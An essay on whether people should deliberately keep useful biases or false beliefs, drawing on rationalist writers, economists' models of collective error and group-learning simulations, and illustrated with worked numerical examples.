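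Cowen is right that nobody starts with an accurate view. But someone who wants to lose her biases can consult sources that don't share them, such as an insurer's records, and a surprising figure will help her. The driver who wants to keep his bias has to avoid those records or explain them away. And if people know as little as Cowen says, it is hard to see how they could tell a healthy dose of ego from an unhealthy one.

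### Biases that aren't worth correcting

Someone who leaves a bias alone only because she has more urgent things to do doesn't have to deceive herself. In *Don't Be “Rationalist”*, Hanson tells people to be honest where truth matters most to them and suggests how.

Hanson thinks people find it hardest to be honest about topics that many people care about, especially how good or valuable they and their friends and rivals are. The closer people work to such topics, the fewer questions they can expect to be honest about. The epidemiologist may be honest about how fast hospitals report odd cases, but not about whether her profession deserves its budget. Hanson also advises people not to base the beliefs they are careful about on the ones they aren't. He expects studying examples of bias and resolving to avoid them to help less than arranging for people to lose something when they are wrong, for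 example by joining a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Josh's job at the fair-trade organisation would have a similar effect on his beliefs about chocolate.

Hanson suggests that anyone who needs an opinion about herself should assume she is like most other people. The epidemiologist should then base her estimate on how often strangers' detection projects have worked, without raising it for her own talent, and the driver should likewise rely on the insurer's figure. Hanson also says that people paid to work on a topic should perhaps give up on being honest about who, if anyone, should be paid to do it. If so, the epidemiologist should ask the foundation to find someone else to compare her system with its rival.

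His advice to spend effort where truth matters most is harder to follow, because a bias can also affect the judgement of where it matters most. Suppose an hour with an instructor would show the driver his true risk. He estimates that wearing the belt would save him 0.5 a day and lose him 1 a day in comfort, so he would turn the lesson down even if it were free. The belt would actually save him 2 a day. For the same reason, a person who chooses which of her biases to correct may leave out the worst ones.

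She can partly protect herself by ranking her beliefs by how much harm an error would do, and giving less weight to how likely an error seems. A crash would cost the driver 10,000 whatever he thinks of his skill. She could also let other people decide what she should check. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommend this as a defence against self-deception, because colleagues with authority to question her beliefs don't share her reasons for protecting them.

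*CONSTANT VIGILANCE!* recounts a disagreement about whether being accurate uses up a limited supply of effort. One of Hanson's readers, Silent Cal, suggested that accuracy might be more like weightlifting, where people get stronger by lifting weights that don't need moving. Hanson replied that even a strong person shouldn't wear himself out at half past four if he has to lift his heaviest weight at five. Alexander preferred to think of accuracy as a habit. When he briefly studied aikido, his instructor told him to use the correct posture all day, even when opening a door, because in a fight he would fall back on whatever he usually did. A habit takes little effort once formed, so dropping it for unimportant topics would not save much.

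Whether it carries over to important topics is less certain. In a later essay, *My Hopes For Rationality*, Hanson says that the methods of analysis that work in engineering and finance are hard to apply to most other subjects. This is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to learn one technique and use it everywhere than for Alexander, whose habit is mainly to ask whether one might be fooling oneself.

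An agent can also correct biases with less effort than it would take to investigate each belief. According to an argument on the economics site Econlib, some errors have causes specific to one situation, while others come from general tendencies, which often take less effort to correct. Suppose the epidemiologist looks up the last twenty of her projects that she gave a 40% chance of success, and finds that two succeeded. If her forecasts had been accurate and the projects independent, the chance of two or fewer successes would have been only about 0.4%. She can now lower all such forecasts to something like 10% without spending a month on any of them.

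A reply on the same site argues that a biased person who makes many quick trials may find the truth better than a careful person who makes a few. This is plausible for a cook who overrates every new recipe, since he can try one each evening and see what his guests leave on their plates. The reply makes an exception for confirmation bias, and a cook who always blamed his guests for disliking the food would learn nothing. The driver could make thousands of trips without learning much, and he might die on the trip that showed him his mistake.

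## Can one deliberate exception be contained?

The epidemiologist would like her 40% to affect how she recruits and how long she keeps going, but not what she tells the foundation. The fullest first-hand account of trying to live with a bias this way is by Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger that advanced AI could pose to humanity. *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014) describes how he kept up beliefs he knew were false because they made him work harder.

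### Soares's two devices

Soares observed that people don't directly control their motivation. Someone can conclude that a problem deserves years of work and still not feel like starting. He imagined a musician who wants to be a rock star. If she cares about good music only as a way to become famous, she grinds through her practice and writes dull songs, whereas she would play in every spare hour if she loved it for itself. Her desire for fame therefore gives her a reason to start loving good music for itself. Soares argued that false beliefs can be useful in the same way, though the musician doesn't need one.

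His milder device was to keep a false belief in a mental compartment and act on it only when he needed it. For example, he thought it moderately likely that he could eventually understand any idea a human being has ever had, but he treated this as certain when he was badly out of his depth in a technical subject. He also told himself while studying that his willpower never ran out. He thought it did, but the slogan stopped him from using tiredness as an excuse before he was really tired. He found the slogan worked better than the more accurate thought that his willpower hadn't run out yet.

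Soares advised anyone who tried this to keep checking the compartments against what they really believed. One of his readers suggested wearing a silly hat while using the false beliefs, or an amulet in public, as a reminder of which beliefs one was using. Some such reminder seems necessary, because a student who tells himself at his desk that he can't run out of willpower should not still believe it when he drives home at two in the morning.

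Soares did not compartmentalize the stronger device. He trained himself to feel that humanity had a hard deadline of 15 years, and he kept that feeling even though it conflicted with his considered judgement. On reflection, he thought that dangerous AI was one possible catastrophe among several, that it was probably decades away, and that he might be wrong about all of this.

Soares justified this with an argument about specialisation. Suppose the most important of ten problems deserves 30% of all research effort. Having 30% of researchers work on it full time is much more efficient than having every researcher give it 30% of her week. But a researcher who feels that her problem is only 30% of what matters will be tempted to work on the others too. He had also found it hard to care about a vague danger in the distant future, however large he calculated it to be. The deadline made his problem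 feel as important as he had concluded it was.

He warned that this could cause guilt, intense stress and a lot of discomfort from holding conflicting beliefs. He called it unhealthy and didn't recommend it, though he was confident he could correct his intuitions if he had to. He was more willing to defend the compartments.

A false deadline can also affect the choice of what to work on. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that dangerous AI arrives within 15 years at 20%. A quick project would be worth 10 whenever the AI arrives. A slow one would be worth 30, but only if the AI arrives after those 15 years, so its expected value is 0.8 × 30 = 24. If he goes by a gut feeling that the chance is 95%, the slow project seems to be worth only 1.5, and he picks the quick one. The feeling would then have to make him 2.4 times as productive to make up for the worse choice.

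Soares could reply that he chose his work by reflection and used the deadline only to get himself to do it. That would help with a choice as obvious as this one. But he also said that intuitions take over whenever a person isn't paying attention, and many choices don't feel like choices. The researcher may just never get round to learning a technique that would take ten years to become useful, without consciously deciding against it.

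Soares's 15 years, counted from 2014, would end in 2029. In 2026, some forecasters expect AI to match people at most kinds of work within a few years, while others expect this around mid-century, so his deadline could turn out to be roughly right. That would not justify how he chose it. He used 15 years because it got him to work, and he would have had the same reason to use it if the evidence had pointed to 2090. Clifford's shipowner was likewise no better justified when his ship arrived safely. A deadline that someone picks for its effect also doesn't change with the evidence, whereas an honest forecaster could have revised her estimate every year as AI improved.

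### Keeping the feeling without the belief

The essay now opens with a note in which Soares disclaims it and says that people can get all the benefits without compromising their accuracy. In a 2023 comment, he explained that he had changed his mind soon after writing it. He thought his mistake was to accept that a determined state of mind had to come with a false belief. In his view, people make this kind of mistake when they learn from their culture that some good thing comes with some bad thing and conclude that they have to take both.

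In *conviction without self deception*, Soares shows how to separate the feeling of certainty from a very high credence. He describes two swimmers who are about to race. One knows that she has a 17% chance of winning. The other is certain that she will win, and most people would expect her to swim harder. Soares points out that what helps her is excitement, focus and a faster heartbeat, none of which is a claim about the world. Because "certainty" can mean either the feeling or the credence, it is easy to think that nobody can have one without the other. When Soares himself starts to feel hopeful, he doesn't suppress the feeling by reminding himself of the odds. He adds that what works differs a good deal from person to person.

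A bet would show whether the swimmer had kept her feeling of confidence separate from her belief about her chances. With a 17% chance of winning, she should want odds of nearly five to one before she bets on herself. If she works herself up before the race and would then bet 100 at even money, she has acquired a false belief along with the feeling, and the bet would lose her 66 on average.

Soares's retraction is some evidence that people can do without the false belief, but it is one person's report about his own mind, and so was his 2014 statement that he had looked for effective alternatives and found none. He may have missed them, or needed years of practice before he could use them. One of his readers seems to have managed without the practice. The reader's wrestling coach used to say that nobody wins without believing he will. The reader laughed at this, went into matches accepting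 that he might lose, and says he won a few that nobody had expected him to win. He thought a wrestler who relied on being sure of victory would crumble as soon as a match went badly.

The same reader objected that people who call a belief "false but useful" stop asking why it is useful and whether something true would work better. Soares answered that his compartment gave him access to a state of mind he found hard to reach otherwise. His later essay on conviction reads almost like an answer to the reader.

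### How one false belief requires others

Yudkowsky argues in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* that facts leave traces in other facts, so a person who lies about one may have to lie about the rest. If someone falsely tells a geologist that a pebble came from a certain beach, the pebble may be the wrong kind of rock or not worn enough, and the liar doesn't know what the geologist will notice. A man who invents a business trip has to invent a client, and when his partner offers to phone his boss to say thank you, he has to say the boss is away.

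Yudkowsky grants that many lies never come to light, but his main point is that people can't tell in advance which lies are safe, because they don't know all the facts that could contradict them. In a later essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, he gives the example of someone who passes off a pebble from a driveway as one from a beach. By his account, a geologist pointed out that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches. This makes the example weaker than he thought, but it still supports his point, because the liar didn't know where driveway pebbles usually come from either.

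He is mostly discussing lies told to other people, but beliefs also depend on each other within one mind. Suppose the epidemiologist's system will work only if hospitals report odd cases in time (a 50% chance), the software recognises an outbreak (50% if they do), and the government acts on the warning (40% if there is one). The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%.

She has to distort at least two of these estimates to reach 40%. Being certain that hospitals would report in time would raise the product to only 20%, and being certain about the government would raise it to only 25%. She might instead believe 80%, 80% and 62.5%, which multiply to 40%, but then all three estimates are wrong.

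Each of these estimates also has other uses. If a colleague asks whether the same hospitals could run a flu survey, she will say that they have an 80% chance of reporting on time. When half of them are late, she has to conclude either that she was wrong about hospitals, which casts doubt on the 40% estimate, or that these hospitals were unusual, in which case she may blame a competent manager.

In *A dialogue on doublethink* (2014), a reply to Soares, a writer called Brienne describes a more ordinary case. She used to be late for everything. Then she somehow learned to look at a deadline, believe in an earlier one, and hide her memory of the real one from herself. She would arrive for what she thought was a two o'clock flight and be surprised to find that it left at half past two. It took her about three months to notice the pattern. She nearly walked out of a few meetings that hadn't started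 yet, so for important meetings she arranged to get a note, at about the time she expected the meeting to begin, saying that she still had ten minutes.

She thought this clearly improved her life, but she gave it up. Soon afterwards, her boyfriend asked her to do something, and she noticed a small stab of dissonance and made herself look into it. He had been telling her for months that she seemed to resent his requests, and she had sincerely denied it. She now found that he was right. Before long she was noticing and following up moments of confusion several times a day, up from a couple of times a week. Her explanation is that people brush such moments aside in a fraction of a second, too quickly to work out whether this is one of the permitted exceptions. If she allowed herself any exceptions, she hesitated each time, and other false beliefs got through.

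A bias could spread this way between beliefs that have no logical connection. Flight times have nothing to do with resentment, but she used the same habit of looking away for both. However, this is only one person's experience. She stopped deceiving herself and started looking hard for confusion at the same time, so the looking alone might explain why she found more of it. She admits that she can't be sure which of these moments she would have missed before.

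Soares wasn't convinced at the time. He replied that many people he knew were better at forming accurate beliefs than he was but got less done because they lacked motivation. He admitted that he couldn't show that his own techniques caused his success. Brienne is now sometimes late because she gave hers up. A calendar reminder to leave home at half past eleven might have kept her punctual without hiding anything from her.

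### Beliefs that never meet

The epidemiologist has to distort her other estimates only if she keeps them consistent with the 40%, and people often don't keep their beliefs consistent. In *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, Anna Salamon asks readers to imagine designing a mind. It would have too many beliefs to revise them all after every observation, so it would need shortcuts for choosing which to revise, and these would miss some that needed revising. For example, someone who is sure there are no ghosts can still be frightened in a haunted house.

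Other divisions persist because they are rewarding. A scientist who likes to think her work is important enjoys believing that her latest theory is too, so she gets into the habit of thinking about its strengths and avoids people who would criticise it. A person with an unpaid bill may stop thinking about money altogether. Salamon regards all these divisions as a defect that harms both accuracy and action, and she ends with ways to reduce them, such as putting evidence in words plain enough for the whole mind to take in.

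If Salamon is right about how minds work, the epidemiologist could believe 40% for the whole system and 50%, 50% and 40% for its parts, and never multiply the three. Her bias would then do less damage than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. A comment under Salamon's essay gives an example in which keeping beliefs separate does good. People who believe in hell but seldom think about it mostly behave like everyone else, while someone who reasoned carefully from the belief might do everything out of fear.

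But she didn't design these divisions and can't choose where they go. The foundation could undo hers just by asking her to estimate each step. She also needs the 40% to keep her going after a bad year, when she must decide whether to continue the project. To get the benefit without the harm, she would have to use 40% to stay determined and 10% to judge whether continuing is sensible, while making a single decision.

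A golfer can aim for a hole-in-one without predicting one. One of Salamon's readers pointed out that golfers try to anticipate a hole-in-one on every shot because they play better that way than when they expect an average shot. The objection to Salamon's essay was that seeing the odds clearly would spoil this. A reply distinguished between aiming wholeheartedly at a hole-in-one and predicting it, since a golfer who predicted it would bet heavily on the shot and be shocked to miss. The reader agreed that golfers don't anticipate a hole-in-one in that way.

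The golfer's anticipation is easy to contain because it affects her swing, after she has already chosen her club. It also isn't clearly a false belief. Another reader thought that delusions were harmless enough for golfers, but not for neurosurgeons or people who build AI systems. A surgeon can perhaps feel the same certainty while her hands are moving, as long as she loses it the moment she has to decide whether to go on cutting.

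### Assuming that the plan will work

People sometimes adopt a false belief because they think it offers their only hope. In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would very probably not survive the development of advanced AI, and answered questions from imagined readers. One reader has a clever scheme for saving the world. There are strong arguments that it can't work, but if those arguments are right, everyone will die whatever he does. So the reader asks whether he should act as if he believed it would work.

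Yudkowsky says no, mainly because he thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because something went unexpectedly well and people who had kept facing the situation as it was were ready to use the opportunity. Someone who had assumed his own scheme would work would be looking for that opportunity in the wrong place. Such schemes also tend to be worse than they seem and can take resources from better ones.

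He adds that people don't make this kind of assumption only once. A man who has assumed that his scheme will work then learns that it needs a law that no parliament is likely to pass. If it doesn't pass, everyone is doomed, so he assumes that it will. Then he learns that the scheme needs a rival company to cooperate. If he makes five such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true whatever happens with the others, the chance that he is right about all of them is

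0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or 0.032%, about 1 in 3,000. The chance would be higher if the assumptions tended to be true together, as they might if one friendly government could bring about several of them. But he is still planning for a world that almost certainly isn't his. According to Yudkowsky, people who reason like this usually don't keep count. Each assumption seems to cost them only a factor of five, and they compare it with certain doom.

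Yudkowsky said that if there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once. This is a sensible warning against making a habit of it, but the limit of one has no mathematical basis. Five independent assumptions that each have a 95% chance of being true have about a 77% chance of all being true, which is far more likely than a single assumption with a chance of 1 in 10,000. A better rule would be to multiply the probabilities and keep track of the result.

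Even the total doesn't settle whether an assumption is harmful. That depends on what the person could have done in the cases he has ruled out. Suppose he really is doomed if the scheme can't work. Let p be the chance that it can, and U(a) the value of doing a if it can. The expected value of a is then

p × U(a) + (1 − p) × 0

The same act is best whether p is 1% or 100%. He will choose well if he assumes that the scheme can work, but he would choose just as well with an accurate credence, so he doesn't need the assumption. If he isn't quite doomed, the zero is wrong, and the assumption can lead him to give up his other chances.

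### Planning for an unlikely case

*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky from the same month, borrows an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should work out which cards could still win her the game (her "outs") and play so that she wins if she draws one, because she will usually lose if she just tries to limit the damage. She doesn't have to believe that she will draw one, and she knows that she will probably lose.

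Suppose some hikers are stranded in a valley. There is a 20% chance that a helicopter will fly over the ridge above them in the morning, and the pilot will see them only if they are up there. If they aren't rescued, they have a 10% chance of walking out over the next few days, as long as they still have food. They should plan for the unlikely case and climb to the ridge, which is the right choice at 20% just as it would be at 100%.

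Now suppose that if they eat all their food tonight, their chance of reaching the ridge in time will rise from 90% to 95%.

| | Chance of survival if the helicopter is certain to come | True chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Climb and save the food | 91% | 26% |
| Climb and eat the food tonight | 95% | 19% |

If the hikers have come to believe the helicopter is coming, they will eat the food and lower their real chance of survival by seven percentage points. They have made only one improbable assumption, and it has already done harm. Their planning assumption became a belief when they used it to decide about the food as well as the climb. A careful hiker could say "let's climb as if it's coming" and still put the chance at 20% when asked about the food.

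The essay applies this to plans that need several things to go right. Suppose humanity will survive only if five independent efforts all succeed, and each has a 20% chance. Someone can reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the other four will succeed, because her work matters only if they do. If she raises her own effort's chance from 20% to 40%, she doubles the chance of survival from 0.032% to 0.064%. But if she believed the other four were sure to succeed, she would think she had raised the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, 625 times the real gain. She might then turn down another project that would do more good.

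The essay accepts Yudkowsky's strategy and disagrees with him mainly about how to stay motivated. Yudkowsky kept the belief accurate and changed the goal. He suggested that people should aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, doubling a tiny chance earns about one point however tiny it was, so there is always something worth achieving.

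A changed goal can mislead people too. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. One project is sure to raise it to 2%, which is worth about one point. Another has a 10% chance of raising it to 50%, which is worth 6.6 points, and otherwise does nothing. Someone who compares the projects by expected points will prefer the first, since a tenth of 6.6 is less than one. But the second would bring the overall chance to 5.9%. She can avoid the mistake by working out the overall chance before converting it into points.

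Most readers who objected to playing to one's outs did so because a card player knows what is in her deck, whereas nobody has a list of the ways a catastrophe might still be averted. People will therefore play to the few outs they can think of and may ruin others without noticing. One reader added that if things might simply turn out less badly than expected, ordinary good play will usually beat a gamble on one particular card. For example, if the hikers burn their tent to signal the helicopter, they may freeze before a shepherd they didn't know about comes over the pass.

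The essay replies that people should spend most of their time looking for outs, and shouldn't carry out bad plans just because the situation is desperate. This is good advice, but it is hard to guard against the danger one of the essay's critics described. A person can come to rely on the assumption that nobody else has a solution just by not asking whether anyone does. If she then adopts a destructive plan to delay AI development, it will seem reasonable to her because of an assumption she never knew she had made.

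## Is a bias that helps one person safe for everyone?

Even if the epidemiologist could keep her 40% from distorting her other beliefs, it would still affect other people. Some biases benefit the person who holds them but mostly harm others, just as a household that burns wet logs enjoys the fire and barely notices its own share of the smoke, while the whole valley breathes the rest.

### Errors that cost the holder almost nothing

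The economist Bryan Caplan thinks people treat some beliefs like consumer goods. In the abstract of a 1999 paper, which Reason quotes in *Rational Irrationality*, he says that people choose to be more irrational when they lose less by it, and that they lose practically nothing by being wrong about politics or religion. He calls this rational irrationality. A shopkeeper who overestimates the demand for umbrellas has to pay for the unsold ones. If she also believes, wrongly, that foreign trade makes her country poorer, she may vote for tariffs, but her one vote will almost never decide an election, so correcting her belief would almost never change the prices she pays.

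In *The myth of the rational voter*, Caplan (2007) argues that the public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners. He opens his chapter on rational irrationality with a remark by Descartes, who expected to find more truth in people's reasoning about their own affairs, where they would suffer for a bad judgement, than in a scholar's speculations.

Voters' errors do much harm only if they lean the same way. An encyclopedia article, also called *Rational Irrationality*, explains that otherwise they would cancel out in the vote. In an essay for History News Network, Caplan calls systematically biased beliefs “mental pollution”. Elections may not correct these beliefs. In *The Logic of Collective Belief*, Caplan argues that competition for votes favours politicians who sincerely share the voters' biases.

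Critics reply that people who vote, and who avoid minor parties so as not to waste their vote, seem to think it might count. If so, they haven't knowingly chosen an error because it does them little harm. But a voter can keep a comfortable error without working out how much it harms her, because nothing happens to her when she is wrong. The critics' point is a stronger objection to calling such errors "rational" than to the claim that they persist.

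Suppose a million people face a disaster in which each would lose 1,000. A comforting bias is worth 1 to each person who holds it, but each holder raises the chance of the disaster by one in a million. One holder's bias adds 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.001 to her own expected loss, so she is 0.999 better off. It adds a million times as much, or 1,000, to the group's total expected loss.

Let B be the comfort, d the increase in the chance of disaster, L the loss to each person and N the number of people. The bias benefits its holder if

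B > d × L

but it benefits the group as a whole only if

B > N × d × L

In this example, the second condition holds only for groups of fewer than 1,000 people. In a village of 500, the comfort would be worth more than the total risk.

If all million people adopt the bias and the increases simply add up, disaster becomes practically certain. Each person has then gained 1 and lost 1,000. Yet no one would be better off giving up the bias on her own, since she would save only 0.001 and lose the comfort.

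Someone who wants to protect humanity has to count the 1,000, so she can't accept this bias. Even if she cares about each stranger's loss only a thousandth as much as her own, the bias does slightly more harm than good by her values.

The same calculation could favour a bias that helps other people. If the epidemiologist's optimism lowered the chance of disaster by one in a million, it would be worth 1,000 to everyone and only 0.001 to her, so she would have far too little selfish reason to adopt it. She therefore can't judge her 40% by its value to her, whether that is high or low. She has to weigh how much her harder work would help other people against how much her bad advice to the foundation would harm them. One adviser can redirect far more money than one voter.

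### When denial spreads through a group

In Caplan's account, each person's error harms the others but doesn't change what they believe. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) shows how one person's denial can also make denial more attractive to others. In its model, members of a group work on a joint project and receive the same news about it. After bad news, each can accept it and stop working, or put it out of mind and carry on. While they wait for the outcome, they also feel better if they believe their prospects are good.

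Suppose a firm is developing a risky product with an 80% chance of good news. If everyone keeps working, the product will bring each person 10 after good news and −10 after bad. Working lowers each person's payoff by 1. An employee's payoff from the product depends 30% on her own work and 70% on her colleagues' work. She values anticipating a result at 0.35 times the result itself.

If she ignores bad news, she wastes 1 on the work and loses another 3 by adding to a bad project, a total loss of 4. How much comfort she gains depends on her colleagues.

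| After bad news, her colleagues | She expects this if she faces it | She expects this if she ignores it | Value of the comfort | Net gain from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 10 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Carry on | −7 | 6 | 4.55 | +0.55 |

In the first row, she works at a firm where people face bad news, so if she remembers none, she assumes the news was good and expects 10. In the second, she knows that everyone there ignores bad news, herself included, so remembering none is no evidence that the news was good. She falls back on the 80% chance of good news and expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Her expectation is lower than in the first row, but her actual situation is much worse, because her colleagues are about to lose her 7 and she can't stop them.

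The same firm could therefore settle into either facing bad news or ignoring it, because nobody gains by doing the opposite of everyone else. But if everyone ignores it, each person loses 11 whenever the news is bad.

Bénabou calls this the principle of Mutually Assured Delusion, and it holds only when other people's optimism does harm. Suppose a football team is a goal down. If a player's teammates refuse to believe they are losing, they run harder and improve her chances, which makes the truth easier for her to bear. In cases like this, one person's denial gives others less reason to deny the truth themselves. Bénabou uses this difference to distinguish valuable group morale from groupthink.

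Both habits can be stable only if the harm from colleagues is large enough. Let q be the chance of good news, G and H the values of the project after good and bad news, and s the share of a person's fortunes that depends on her colleagues. The condition is

(1 − q) × (G − H) < s × (−H)

Here the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If her colleagues determined only 30% of her fortunes, the right side would be 3 and the firm could not have both habits available.

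Bénabou cites evidence that fits the model. Enron's employees kept an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's stock, though most could have sold at nearly any point. Middle managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, which suggests they believed in what they were selling. But he says nobody had yet formally studied such denial across a whole firm or market, and people may hold on to bad investments for other reasons.

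A global catastrophe fits his conditions unusually well. Nobody can leave, and one person can do little about the danger. If most people ignore it, facing it alone is especially unpleasant. In a hierarchy, denial also tends to spread downwards, because a manager's mistakes hurt her staff more than theirs hurt her. The epidemiologist's staff would find it harder to admit that the system was failing if she had already decided not to notice.

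According to Bénabou, organisations may do well to protect dissenters before bad news arrives, because afterwards everyone may want to silence whoever brings it. The epidemiologist could hire an outside engineer to report to the foundation every year, and sign the contract while she still puts the chance at 10%.

### When overconfidence wins contests

Groups also contain rivals, and a bias can spread because it helps a person take something from them. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modelled two individuals who each decide whether to claim a resource. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each knows her own strength, unless she is biased about it, but judges her rival's with some error. She claims the resource only if she thinks she is stronger.

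Suppose two farmers want a meadow worth 10, and each would lose 4 in a fight over it. Anna is slightly weaker than her neighbour, but half the time he overestimates her and stays at home. If she judges herself accurately and follows the rule, she never claims the meadow and gets nothing. If she is overconfident enough to claim it, she gains 10 half the time and loses 4 the other half, for an average gain of 3. If each farmer would lose 12 in a fight instead, the same overconfidence would leave her 1 worse off on average.

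Johnson and Fowler modelled a population in which more successful strategies spread. When errors about rivals are always the same size, overconfidence takes over if the resource is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight, and underconfidence does better if it is worth less than a third of the cost. In between, the population can be a mixture of the two, or unbiased if the errors are small. In a second version, where errors follow a bell curve, overconfidence does better when the resource is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost, and underconfidence does better below that.

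The result depends on people being unsure how strong their rivals are. If everyone could judge rivals exactly, the weaker one would always give way and nobody would fight. The result also assumes that people follow a rule of making a claim only when they think they are stronger. Anna could know that she is weaker, work out that her neighbour will probably stay at home half the time, and claim the meadow anyway. Like the mayor with his flood gate, she needs the false belief only if she can't change the rule she acts on.

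Most of what Anna wins would otherwise have gone to her neighbour. The two farmers gain 10 between them when one claims the meadow, but only 10 − 8 = 2 when both do. If their fights also burned 100 worth of other people's crops, overconfidence would spread just as fast, because neither farmer would pay for them.

The model therefore explains why a bias might be common, but gives no reason to think the bias is good for a population. Johnson and Fowler find that more valuable resources lead to more conflict, and that greater uncertainty about rivals favours stronger biases. They expect overconfidence to be especially common in international relations and with complex new technologies, where a mistaken claim can hurt many people who had no part in it.

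### When biased people make a better-informed group

In some models, though, a bias makes the person who holds it a worse reasoner and her group a better one. Research groups can agree too early. For much of the twentieth century, doctors believed that stomach acid caused ulcers. A 1954 study persuaded them that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and few people kept looking for them there until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that bacteria were a major cause.

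Zollman (2009) uses this history to introduce a model of scientific communities. Each scientist chooses between two methods whose success rates nobody knows, tests the one she thinks better, and shares her results with the colleagues she is in touch with. They all update their beliefs correctly. But a run of bad luck can make the better method look worse, and if everyone then drops it, no new results can correct the mistake. Zollman found that communities avoid this mistake more often when scientists see fewer of each other's results.

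For example, suppose three doctors each give ten patients a new treatment that cures 60%, and they know that the old one cures 50%. Each doctor drops the new treatment if it cures fewer than half of the patients she knows about. If the three pool their results, there is about a 10% chance that all of them drop it. If each looks only at her own patients, one of them may well drop it, but the chance that all three do is about 0.5%. Any doctor who continues can show the others her results later.

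Stubbornness can also keep a method in use. In Zollman's model, a community can benefit from scientists who start with beliefs so extreme that a few bad results don't change their minds. But if these scientists also hear little from each other, they never agree. He concludes that diverse views are valuable only for a time.

In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) ask whether confirmation bias would have the same effect. Their agents choose between two arms of a slot machine. One pays out 50% of the time and the other 49.9%, a difference so small that if someone pulled each arm 1,000 times, the worse one would come out ahead nearly half the time. In every round, each agent pulls her preferred arm 1,000 times and reports her results to the whole group.

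She always counts her own results, but may ignore other people's. If she thought a result had probability p before she heard it, she accepts it with probability

pᵗ

where t is the strength of her bias. When t is 0, she accepts everything. A result that she gave a 10% chance gets through 56% of the time if t is 0.25, and only 17% of the time if t is 0.75.

Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulated groups for each setting. Within this range, groups with a stronger bias agreed on the better arm more often. The agents who liked that arm took longer to give it up after a run of bad luck, so the group kept testing both arms.

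The biased groups also took longer to agree. All the unbiased groups had agreed within 10,000 rounds, but some groups with the strongest bias still hadn't after 30,000. Gabriel and O'Connor say a group that needs a decent answer quickly may do better with less stubbornness.

This matters a lot in an emergency. Suppose doctors must agree on one of two vaccines before using either. One saves 110 lives a month and the other saves 100. Unbiased doctors agree after one month and choose correctly 70% of the time, so from then on they save an average of 107 lives a month. Biased doctors take six months and choose correctly 80% of the time, so they then save an average of 108 a month, but it takes them 45 years to catch up in total lives saved.

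The form of the bias also matters. In the version above, agents have some chance of accepting even a very surprising result. In their earlier study, Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a rule that makes agents reject any result they find too unlikely. Some groups then split permanently, because the agents who preferred the worse arm rejected the evidence that could have changed their minds.

In a talk at the London School of Economics, Zollman described another model in which biased scientists beat unbiased ones, but called such communities "very fragile". A small change in who talks to whom could turn an excellent community into an abysmal one. Someone who adopted a bias for the good of her profession would need to know how her colleagues were connected, how biased they already were, and how much time they had.

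### Getting the benefit without the false belief

In all of these models, the group gains because somebody keeps testing the less popular option, and that person doesn't have to believe in it. A foundation could fund nine laboratories to study acid and a tenth to look for bacteria, and the tenth could do good work even if its researchers thought the bacterial explanation had a 10% chance of being right.

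*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists many ways to keep a group from agreeing too soon, including sparse social networks, noisy communication and individual inertia. In *Better than best*, Wu (2024) found in simulations that groups whose members copied a random colleague's solution from among those better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. Members who copy a better solution in this way don't have to think it is the best.

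People sometimes make deliberate errors for similar reasons. A former infantry officer, commenting on Econlib, described how soldiers walk through a wood to a particular point on a road. If they aim straight for it, they will drift a little and won't know which way to turn when they reach the road. So they aim well to the left and turn right at the road. Their route is biased, but they know exactly where they mean to go.

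The foundation's advisers may share the popular view and refuse to pay the tenth laboratory, and its staff may want to leave for work that is more likely to make their names. In medicine, it would also be unethical for a doctor to give patients a treatment she thinks is inferior just so that her profession can learn from it. If doctors honestly disagree, each can test the treatment she prefers, and the foundation can support both. This is a better argument for leaving honest disagreement alone than for creating a false belief.

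Advocates can also argue for views they don't hold, as lawyers do. Gabriel and O'Connor describe a theory by the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that confirmation bias evolved because people who disagree have to find good arguments for their own side. An assigned advocate can look for those arguments too. She may give up sooner than a believer would, though paying her by results would help. Cardiff University's *how should we live our intellectual lives* adds that when the people arguing are highly biased, they may end up further apart, so they need open-minded judges or moderators. The epidemiologist could argue for her system as hard as she likes if somebody else decided how to spend the money and knew she was arguing a case.

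A group that needs errors to learn from could also use the ones people already make. *In cautious defense of bias* borrows the philosopher John Stuart Mill's argument that refuting false views helps people understand the true one. Mill was defending people's freedom to express such views. His argument doesn't require anyone to become mistaken on purpose, and people already seem to hold plenty of false views to refute.

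### Misleading people for their own safety

Officials who accept all this about themselves may still want the public to believe something false. In an emergency, a frightening exaggeration might get people to evacuate, and a reassuring one might prevent panic buying.

The advice on masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic is a well-known but disputed example. On 29 February 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said masks did not protect the general public from the virus, and that communities would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. About five weeks later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised Americans to wear cloth masks in public. In June, Anthony Fauci, a leading government adviser on the pandemic, said health officials had worried about a shortage.

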